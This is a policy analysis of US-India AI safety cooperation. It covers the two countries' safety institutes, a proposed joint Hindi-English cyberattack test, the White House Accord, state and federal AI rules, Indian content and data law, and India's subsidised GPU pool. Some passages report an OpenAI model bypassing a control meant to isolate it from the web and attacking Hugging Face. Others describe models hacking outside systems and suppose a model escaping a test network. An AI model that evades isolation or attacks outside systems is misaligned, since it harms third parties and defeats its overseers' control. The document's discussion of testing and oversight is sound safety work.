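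Information about American models has probably become scarce. The 2026 publications that NIST lists include assessments of three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3). Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns* reports that the White House limited public access to test reports because they could reveal sensitive information about frontier systems. Catenaa is not a strong source, but its account fits the questions from Congress.

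Some secrecy may be reasonable, because a full report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. But a report can leave out the method and still include how often the model succeeded and whether its safeguards worked. If even those results are unpublished, an Indian bank choosing between an American and a Chinese model can read an official American list of the Chinese model's faults but nothing comparable about the American one.

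The findings on Chinese models may still be right. Japan's AI safety institute tested GLM-5.3 separately and published its results on October 30. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. Two institutes independently found the model worrying, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

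Critics also worry about the staff's informal reporting to the White House. According to the Associated Press, they fear that political staff could soften findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's, and OpenAI has also urged policymakers to increase it. But more attention and money would not address the critics' fear. If the centre published its results, outsiders could look for signs of interference. As things stand, an Indian partner would have to trust that an unpublished result had not been softened.

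### India's hub and spokes

India chose a different design, called the "hub-and-spoke" model. A small central office (the hub) coordinates universities, research institutes and companies (the spokes), which take on projects under the Safe and Trusted AI part of the IndiaAI Mission, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

Using universities is a cheap way to begin, because they already employ the researchers. It also suits a country with many languages, since a team in Chennai can test models in Tamil while another in Kolkata tests them in Bengali. It is less suitable for secret work, because a developer that might trust one government building with an unreleased model would be much more nervous about a dozen campuses, each with its own computers, students and visitors. Professors also teach and write papers, so they may not be free in the month before a release.

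It is unclear whether India's institute exists yet. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau counted it among India's new institutions for governing AI. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote in March that the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust". But in October the IndiaAI Mission's Sudeep Shrivastava told a conference that the mission would add projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard. Most likely, the projects exist but the central office is unfinished.

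MeitY has moved faster on policy. It has already set up an AI Governance and Economic Group, in which several ministries coordinate national AI policy, according to Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*. Officials can therefore discuss the risks of a new model there, but India has no fully established body to measure them.

MeitY chose the first eight projects in 2024 and another five in 2025. The first group includes tools for checking whether a model is fair, auditing algorithms, protecting privacy and making a model forget particular data. Three of the later five detect deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI). A fourth looks for gender bias in language models for farmers. The fifth, Anvil, attacks language models to find their weak points and is the closest to CAISI's work.

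The mission has announced the names and aims of the tools, but it does not appear to have published scores that would let a hospital or bank compare the models it might buy. In 2024 the government allotted only 204.6 million rupees to Safe and Trusted AI over five years, or about 0.2 percent of the IndiaAI Mission's total. CAISSI receives about 20 times as much per year, which is still modest for a country with so many frontier developers.

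These subjects are sensible choices for India because cloned voices that trick pensioners out of their savings and AI farm advisers that give women worse answers than men already do harm. CAISI's tests for weapons and cyberattacks would not detect either problem. But the Indian projects do not show whether a frontier model could find a security flaw in an Indian bank's software.

Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur, which leads one of the network's deepfake projects, complained in October that India has no AI safety benchmark. That is a little too harsh if it covers research on bias, because Indian academics published IndiBias, a dataset for measuring social bias in the Indian context, in 2024. But Vatsa is right about the larger problem, because developers do not routinely report results on an Indian safety test when they release a model, and India has no recognised test of its own for dangerous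 cyber abilities.

Pressure to do more grew in autumn 2026. Accidents with AI agents revived a debate about whether India needed independent testing and binding oversight, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that other countries would otherwise decide what AI safety means for the developing world.

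India's institute also has a conflict of interest. MeitY funds Indian models through the same mission that funds the safety projects, so a tester may have to report that one of the ministry's own investments is unsafe. CAISI has a similar problem, since Commerce promotes American AI exports. Joint testing could help with both, because each institute would have less reason to protect the other country's companies.

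### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States announced an international network of AI safety institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, having dropped "safety" from its name as the American institute did.

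India was not a founding member. It announced its institute two months after the San Francisco meeting, and there has been no clear public sign that it has since joined. An unfinished institute need not keep India from joining, because Australia was a founding member about a year before it announced an institute.

Membership would give India a say in how countries measure AI. In early 2026, the network published key practices and open questions on measurement, according to NIST. Such documents influence what counts as a failure in later tests. If the common methods cover only English, a developer can pass the tests without finding out how its model behaves in Hindi. India would bring the network language expertise that most other members lack.

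The United States and India have not announced an agreement on joint testing, and no joint test has publicly followed the promise of common benchmarks under iCET. Britain, by contrast, signed a memorandum with the United States in April 2024 that planned joint tests and staff exchanges. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together within the year, and NIST also lists joint work by the two in 2026. The British agreement was not a treaty, so India could sign a similar one without giving up strategic autonomy. But Britain had a well-funded institute with its own testers, so the Americans gained something from working with it.

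### A joint test in Hindi and English

Suppose an American developer plans to release a frontier model in a month, and both governments want to know whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks. The testers also want to know whether it matters if the criminal writes in Hindi or English.

A model could be more dangerous in Hindi than in English, or less. Its developer may have used many English examples and few Hindi ones to train it to refuse dangerous requests, so that it refuses in English and helps in Hindi. But it may also understand technical instructions less well in Hindi and give worse help. A good test measures refusals and ability separately, because a model that answers every dangerous request badly is less dangerous than one that answers a few well.

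| Step | CAISSI today | IndiaAI Safety Institute today |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, if the developer agrees | No announced route |
| Clearance | Yes, with the NSA for classified work | Not for American classified tests |
| Test set | Strong on cyberattacks; would need help with Hindi | Strong on Hindi; no recognised cyber test |
| Compute | Yes | Yes for open-weight models; otherwise depends on the developer |
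| Publication | Possible, but the White House may object | Possible for its own work, but not for confidential American results |

The developer could keep the model on its own servers and give a few named Indian researchers temporary accounts, so the model's weights would not leave the company. If the company refused to give them accounts, India could send its test questions to CAISI, whose staff would run them and send back the scores. That could work under the existing American agreements if the developer did not object.

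The weakness is that India could not check the answers itself. It could repeat some of the questions once the model was on sale and compare the results. A difference would give the two institutes something specific to discuss, but it would not prove cheating, since developers often adjust safeguards just before release.

The simplest solution to the clearance problem is to leave out the classified benchmarks. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so a useful test without secrets is possible. India and the United States have had an agreement on protecting classified military information since 2002, which could make some sharing easier later, but the NSA would still have to agree to share these benchmarks.

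Even in an unclassified test, American lawyers would need to check whether sending the model's output to India counted as an export if that output included working attack code. The institutes could avoid most of this problem by exchanging scores and short descriptions instead of the code.

India has the most to offer in writing the test set. The two teams could write 200 requests, some for help with attacks and others for ordinary security work, such as repairing a faulty program. The harmless requests matter because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

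The team would then prepare each request in three versions: English, Hindi in its own script, and the mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters that many Indians type on their phones. Machine translation alone would not be enough, because Indian programmers use many English technical terms and a stiff literary translation might confuse the model for reasons unrelated to safety. Two people should translate each request separately and settle their differences. Graders who know both languages and understand hacking should mark the answers.

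The number of requests also matters. Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of the harmful requests in English and 88 percent in Hindi. With 50 harmful requests in each language, that 7-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could easily be luck. With 200 in each language, the margin would be about 5 points, and the testers could be fairly confident that the gap was real. They would therefore need 200 harmful requests and a separate set of harmless ones. Repeating the same 50 requests would not solve the problem, because they might all be unusual in the same way.

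CAISI has done some of the groundwork. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from early 2026, covers how to run such tests, and another NIST publication covers the statistical analysis. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST also has a new platform that grades models on exclusive data. Private questions are useful because a model may have seen public ones in training. India could contribute a private set of Hindi questions and withhold part of it, so that neither CAISI nor the developer could prepare for that part.

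The written questions need very little computing power. If the teams asked 400 questions in three versions, five times each, they would collect 6,000 answers. At the prices Basis Point Insight gives for Sarvam's large model, answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about 100 rupees in total, plus a little for the questions. A frontier model costs far more per answer, but the bill would still be small.

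Practical hacking tests take more time and work. The testers put the model in an isolated network, give it tools and instructions in one language, and see whether it can break into a target. One attempt can run for hours, and the testers have to keep the model inside the test network. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for such work, including watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, keeping the evidence and notifying the government.

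A joint test would complicate the last of these practices, because two governments might need to know if a model escaped. Suppose a model in an American test got out and reached a computer in Pune. The institutes should agree in advance who stops the test, who calls the Indian authorities and how quickly. That agreement would be useful even if they never ran another joint test.

The institutes should also agree on what to publish before they see any results. A short report could give the model's refusal rate in each language and the share of hacking tasks it completed, but leave out the questions and attack methods. The developer could have a few weeks to fix serious problems before the report comes out. If the institutes waited until after the tests to agree, the developer and the White House would have strong reasons to oppose publishing an embarrassing result, and India would have little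 power to insist.

For an unreleased model, CAISI could carry out most of the English half of a joint test today, and Indian universities could write much of the Hindi half. But they lack permission to combine the two halves and a promise to publish the result.

Testing an open-weight model would avoid most of these obstacles. Neither institute would need the developer's permission, and India could run the model on the IndiaAI Mission's GPUs. Japan tested GLM-5.3 six weeks after CAISI did, so an Indian team with the right skills could have done the same and added tests in Hindi. A first joint project should probably include American and Indian open-weight models as well, because testing only a Chinese one could look more like help with Washington's campaign against Chinese AI than a safety test.

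A serious limit of testing open-weight models is that criminals can download them as soon as the institutes can. The results can help banks and cyber agencies prepare, but they cannot lead the developer to fix copies already in circulation. The testers need access before release so that the developer can fix problems before the model spreads.

### What would show that cooperation is real

The first sign of progress toward joint testing would be the Indian government, on its own, formally constituting its institute, naming a director, and giving it a budget and a few permanent testers. Until then, American officials who want to cooperate have to contact either a ministry or individual professors.

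A written agreement between the institutes would mean more than another declaration between governments if it named a model, a date and the people responsible. India's entry into the international network would be encouraging, but only modestly, since a country can attend meetings without running any tests. Regular staff exchanges would be stronger evidence than membership, because they cost money and require each side to trust the other with some of its methods.

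Giving Indian testers access to an American model before its release would be a major step, because it would show that the developer, CAISI and probably the White House had accepted India as a partner in safety as well as a market. A single company could offer this on its own, as Anthropic did when it gave the British institute early access to Mythos, but India's access would be more secure if it did not depend on one company's goodwill.

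The most convincing evidence that the two institutes can test AI together would be a published joint report describing a serious fault in an American model. CAISI would have to publish something that could hurt American sales in India, and India would have to show that it could find a fault American testers had missed. A good test in Hindi might well reveal such a fault.

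## Do the two countries' AI rules fit together?

Neither safety institute can give developers orders, so AI companies' duties come from elsewhere. In the United States, the binding rules on advanced models come from states, especially California, while the federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises. India has no AI law, but its national laws on online content and personal data apply to AI companies, and they are stricter than American law on labeling content, removing it and handling children's data. A company can obey both countries' rules, but it has to do much of the work twice because its filings with one country's regulators don't count in the other.

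### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Microsoft and Amazon, which plan two of the largest data centre investments in India, did not sign.

The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

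1. The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. This covers dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and the risk that the model breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
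4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The outside audit and the board committee are probably the most useful parts, because the leading developers already had internal controls. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that these controls sometimes fail. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had bypassed a control meant to isolate it from the web. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly could overrule the executives.

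But nothing forces a company to keep its promise. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The auditors report to the company's own board, so CAISSI and the public may not learn what they find. In theory, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could accuse a company of deception if it broke a public promise, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

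The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and left open turning the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord a start. Indian users should get some of the benefit, since a company that monitors a model for American customers is usually monitoring the one it sells in India. But India has no part in the meetings where six American companies will decide what a good audit includes.

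### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Republicans tried more than once in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When Congress did not act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December, directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

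The administration has continued to push for federal rather than state regulation of AI in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

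None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state laws. EPIC is probably right about the executive order, which directs federal officials but leaves state laws in force until a court or Congress removes them. However, pressure can still lead states to change their laws. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notices.

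California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a binding American safety law for frontier models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

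Most new state laws cover narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about jobs or loans. Companies can also face claims under older laws. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face attack, partly under a state law against computer fraud.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the main attempt at a compromise. In June they released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which took material from the broader Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) explains in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

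The FRONTIER Act would turn some of the accord's promises into law. Frontier developers would have to manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not set their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

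By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). This makes a federal standard more likely to pass but less likely to replace state laws. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", in which Congress would set minimum requirements and states could go further. For example, if federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, California could still require a report within 24.

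Part of the industry wants Congress to set AI safety standards. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the new Congress for them two days after the election (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). But Trump opposes federal AI legislation and can veto it, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Indian officials who want to align their rules with America's therefore have no single set of American rules to work from, and probably won't have one in 2027 either.

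### India regulates AI through other laws

MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 set out a national approach but are not binding. The draft, open for comment until February 2025, covered developers, businesses that deploy AI, and users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India*. The draft also recommended self-regulation and a permanent committee of ministries, as Adgully reported in *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback*. The final version has seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and advises the government to rely on existing laws and amend them where it finds gaps.

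One of those gaps concerns chatbots. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects "intermediaries", such as social networks, from liability for what their users post, as long as they follow certain rules. A chatbot writes its own text, and the committee that drafted the Guidelines doubted that the protection covered systems that generate content. An American company therefore cannot be sure whether its chatbot is protected or which of the attached duties apply to it.

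The ministry has also used advisories, which are formal letters to companies. In March 2024 it told platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models in India, then dropped the demand two weeks later. Advisories are not binding under Indian law but show how the government is thinking, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. This one showed that the ministry was willing to consider requiring approval before release, which no American government has required of AI developers in general.

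India's binding rules on synthetic content took effect on February 20, 2026, the day India joined Pax Silica. They cover realistic images, audio and video that AI has made or altered, but not ordinary text or routine editing. A service that creates such content has to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent hidden marker that shows where it came from. A social network with more than five million Indian users also has to ask people whether their uploads are synthetic and check their answers.

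The same amendments give intermediaries three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. They have two hours from the victim's complaint to remove intimate images posted without consent. A company that misses a deadline can lose its protection from liability. American federal law gives platforms 48 hours to remove such intimate images and has no equivalent of India's general three-hour rule.

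**Personal data.** India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 but did not issue the detailed rules until November 2025. The rules introduce the law in three stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The government can set up the Data Protection Board, which will hear cases and impose fines |
| November 2026 | Companies that manage people's consent for them can register |
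| May 2027 | Main duties on notice, consent, security, deletion and children's data |

From May 2027, Indian law will normally require AI companies to get clear consent before using an Indian's personal data, and users must be able to read the request in English or any of 22 Indian languages. Companies with poor security could face fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees. However, the law exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which leaves developers a lot of training material. The United States has no general federal privacy law, although around 20 states have their own.

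**Data localisation.** India does not generally require companies to keep personal data in the country, but it can do so in several ways. The central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India since 2018. Under the new data rules, the government can name types of personal data that the largest companies may not send abroad and restrict transfers to particular countries. Krishnan has said the government was also considering a requirement to store AI models locally. The finance ministry's proposal for local copies of data would add to these powers.

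Copyright could become another difference. India's industry department consulted until February 2026 on how copyright law should apply to AI training, as BestMediaInfo reported in *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6*. The department's working paper proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawful access to, but requiring them to pay royalties. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether a developer needs permission.

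### India's delayed decision

The accord started an argument in India about whether to copy it. Five days after the signing, Business Standard published *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), in which most of the people interviewed wanted an Indian version. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought it should include tests before deployment, independent audits, reports of serious problems and named people responsible for risks. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat wanted a commitment that AI would work reliably in Indian languages, which the American accord does not mention.

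Srikanth Velamakanni, the chairman of the technology industry association Nasscom, went further, calling voluntary measures "necessary but woefully insufficient" and asking for binding rules on transparency and incidents. He cited aviation and pharmaceuticals, where competent regulators have made products safer and won the public's trust without stopping innovation. His call for regulation is notable because he represents the industry and also runs an AI company, Fractal.

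The failures at OpenAI support Velamakanni's argument, since the company already had internal controls and people who warned that something was wrong. The comparison with aviation is weaker, because aviation regulators have decades of accident data and agreed tests, while researchers are still working out how to measure what a frontier model can do. India also lacks a fully established safety institute to check whether a company has met a technical standard. It could enforce a duty to report incidents or publish a safety plan much sooner than such a standard, because officials don't need to test a model to tell whether a company has filed a report.

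Velamakanni also wanted to ensure that safety rules did not cut Indians off from frontier models. Ganesh Gopalan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, wanted foreign frontier models to follow the same rules as Indian ones, because they compete for the same customers. These two aims could conflict. If India applied demanding rules to everyone, a small Indian company might struggle to pay for compliance, while an American one might delay releasing its models in India.

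On October 8, four days after these comments, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He said it would form the basis for regulations and cover safety, security and retraining workers, but that industry would have to carry out "a bulk of these regulations", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical tools, and was particularly worried about deepfakes. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* also lists psychological risks as a topic.

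On October 23, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, though only months earlier the government had said it did not need a law covering all sectors, as EconoTimes noted in *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The deadline for the consultation paper passed in early November. The paper had still not been published by December 6, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced the day before that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

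The ministry's explanation is plausible, because a paper that focused on deepfakes and barely covered frontier models would have looked out of date immediately. But models will keep improving, so the ministry could give the same reason for another delay in March or June. Officials could avoid this by publishing the parts that depend least on the newest models, such as those on who is legally responsible for a chatbot's answers.

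### One chatbot in two countries

Suppose a large American developer offers the public in both countries a general chatbot that answers questions, makes images, and can chat with lonely users like a friend. The company trains its own frontier models, has signed the accord, and has more than five million users in India. Its main duties at the end of 2026 would be as follows.

| Subject | United States | India |
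|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it, under California law | No binding duty |
| Outside audit | Promised in the accord, but voluntary | None for safety; a yearly data protection audit from May 2027, if the government designates the company |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report cyber incidents to the national response team within six hours |
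| Telling users it is AI | Required in California if a companion chatbot could mislead people | No general duty for text |
| AI-made images | Hidden marker and an optional visible label, under a California law due to start in August 2026 | Visible label and, where feasible, a hidden marker |
| Self-harm | Have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, under California's companion chatbot law | No specific rule |
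| Children's data | Parental consent for under-13s | Parental consent for under-18s, from May 2027 |
| Where data is kept | No general storage rule, but limits on sending sensitive data to China and some other countries | No general storage rule, but the government can impose one |

The company can meet most of these duties by following the stricter rule everywhere. Putting a visible label and a hidden marker on every image should satisfy India and most of what California requires. If the company prepares an incident report within six hours, it will easily meet California's deadline. It would still have to send a different report to each government's office, because the two governments define incidents differently. For example, a model that helps someone plan a chemical attack could be a critical safety incident in California without being a cyber incident in India.

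Children's data will be harder. U.S. federal law lets a 16-year-old open an account without a parent's consent, but India will require that consent from May 2027. The company will have to find out how old its Indian users are and check that the person consenting is an adult. This probably means collecting more information about families, including those who share one phone. Applying the same check in America would lose the company many teenage users, so it will more likely build a separate system for India.

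The company's status would change again if it sold to Indian government departments. Vaishnaw plans to approve a list of companies and allow only those to bid for national and state AI projects. He has not explained whether an American company could join the list. For a company that wants public contracts, the list could matter more than any of the rules in the table.

### Is light regulation the same thing in both countries?

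Both governments call their approach to AI regulation light, but they mean different things. The Trump administration mainly wants to avoid rules on how companies build models. Indian officials have so far avoided a general AI law, but they are used to telling internet companies what content to remove and how quickly. An American developer could therefore find India more relaxed than California about how it trains a model, but much stricter about what the model produces.

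The two countries' AI rules are currently compatible only in that a company can follow one country's rules without breaking the other's. They are not aligned, though the two governments pledged in February to align their regulatory systems. Complying with both is hardest for an Indian start-up that wants to sell in America, because it has to follow the laws of many states and watch for changes in Washington.

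The Indian consultation paper could settle much of the uncertainty if MeitY used it to explain whether responsibility for harm caused by a chatbot falls on the company that trained the model, the one that built the product, or both. MeitY would also have to specify which duties are binding, and whether they apply to every developer or only to those above a certain size. A high threshold would protect Indian start-ups, but nearly all the companies above it would be American, so Washington might see it as discrimination.

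The paper should also explain whether India would accept work that a company has already done elsewhere. For example, a developer could send MeitY the safety plan it publishes in California, with an added section on Indian languages, and the results of the outside audit it promised in the accord. India would get information it does not have now, without a second audit. A common form for incident reports would also help, even if each government kept its own deadline.

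Two possible Indian rules would be much harder to reconcile with the American approach. If MeitY revived its 2024 demand for permission before release, it would have a power over American models that no general licensing law gives the U.S. government. If it required companies to store frontier models in India, a developer would have to keep its most valuable file in a foreign data centre, where it might be easier to steal. Many developers would probably refuse, and the U.S. government might support them. MeitY could remove both worries by ruling out these measures for ordinary commercial models and keeping stricter terms for systems that handle defence or other critical work.

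## Who controls the computing power India uses?

Indian companies run most of the GPUs in the government's subsidised pool, and American companies run the largest cloud services. The U.S. government decides whether either can import more American chips. In a dispute with Washington, an Indian company could probably keep using the GPUs it already has, but an Indian customer of an American cloud service might lose access the same day.

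### Private data centres and a public pool

In the United States, private companies pay for most AI data centres and decide who uses them. The largest companies keep much of the capacity for their own models and rent out the rest. A researcher who needs 500 GPUs has to find the money and compete with other customers. This system has produced an enormous amount of computing power, but companies now want more than the country can supply, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, Rhodium Group's October 2026 report on Indian data centres.

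India also has a commercial market for computing power, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the sellers, but the IndiaAI Mission pays part of the cost for projects that officials approve. A good project with little money therefore has a better chance of getting computing power in India, as long as officials recognise its merit.

India generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has only about 3 percent of its data centre capacity, according to Singh and colleagues in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection. Developers can train a model on rented computers abroad, so a country can have an AI industry without many data centres. Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) accepts this but argues that local centres make digital services more resilient.

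### How the IndiaAI pool works

Companies, not the government, own most of the pool. They bid to supply GPU time at an hourly price, and the winners buy and run the chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 successful bidders, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. In August the government told parliament there were 15, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

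The suppliers are mostly Indian, but the chip designers are American: Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, and about 77 percent were Nvidia H100s or the slightly newer H200s.

A start-up, university or researcher applies to the mission by describing a project on an online portal. If officials approve the project, they allot it a number of GPU-hours, which one of the suppliers provides. The lowest bids in the first three rounds averaged about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and about 140 for an H100. Users pay around 65 rupees, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), so the government covers a little over 40 percent of the average price. A start-up that used 64 GPUs for 30 days would pay about 3 million rupees instead of 5.3 million.

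By October the mission had brought in more than 38,000 GPUs. It has asked for another 10,000. The government would take 3,000 of these for its own use, and companies would bid to supply the rest. Business Standard reports that officials expect the total to pass 50,000. Separately, the government has ordered a system for its own data centre in Delhi that can perform about 1.1 billion billion calculations a second.

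### Are the GPUs busy?

Subsidised users appear to leave most of the pool unused. By August, officials had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, an amount that 38,000 GPUs could supply in about ten days. Actual use may be even lower, because projects do not have to use all the hours they receive.

The comparison is rough because the pool grew over time and the 9.3 million hours may not include training for the 20 Indian foundation models, which the parliamentary reply lists separately. Suppliers can also have other customers. But a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and Rhodium Group calls Indian compute "severely underutilized" despite the subsidies.

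Indian AI companies describe the opposite problem. Two weeks after the official's comment, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that they had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power.

Both accounts could be true. A company training a large model needs thousands of identical GPUs in one place for weeks, so a few hundred idle ones at each of 14 suppliers would not help much. Some companies also want chips newer than the H100, or need GPUs permanently to serve paying customers. A grant of hours for one project doesn't provide permanent access. MeitY could settle the question by publishing how many GPUs of each type are in use each month and how long applicants wait.

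In the new round, the ministry instead plans to buy up to five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and distribute it as users apply. This moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to taxpayers. Buying every hour on 7,000 GPUs for five years at the earlier average price would cost about 35 billion rupees, a third of the IndiaAI Mission's original budget. It would provide 33 times as many hours as the 237 projects had received.

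Sahdev objects that compute already takes more than 40 percent of the mission's budget and is the one input that gets cheaper without public money. Sahdev would rather pay for data in Indian languages, which foreign companies have less reason to collect. The cost argument is strong against a five-year purchase, since the government could be paying 2026 prices for outdated chips in 2031. It is weaker when a researcher needs a GPU this year, and the current shortage of memory chips shows that prices don't fall steadily.

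Officials also want the suppliers to sell spare capacity worldwide at commercial prices, which would keep them profitable until Indian demand grows. Some of the most eager foreign customers would probably be Chinese, and selling to them would raise questions under American export law.

### The diffusion rule and its long withdrawal

Before 2025, U.S. controls on advanced AI chips targeted China and countries through which chips might reach it. India was not among them, so Indian companies could normally buy GPUs without a licence.

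On January 15, 2025, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions. It also controlled the weights of some of the most advanced closed models for the first time.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
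|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 close allies | Largely free |
| Two | Most countries, including India | Small orders exempt; larger ones subject to national caps or special approval |
| Three | China and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule's best-known limit was India's national cap of about 50,000 GPUs, but its limit on individual cloud companies might have mattered more to American investors. A U.S. chip executive told Chaudhuri and colleagues that a large American cloud company could place no more than 7 percent of its capacity in any one country subject to such a cap. A company with a million GPUs could have put at most 70,000 in India, regardless of demand there.

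Officials intended the rule to stop smuggling and keep the largest training centres out of unfriendly countries. Experts at Carnegie India's meeting in April 2025 accepted that aim, but they wanted the caps to reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States, three changes that would each have helped India.

Most of the rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would withdraw and replace the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

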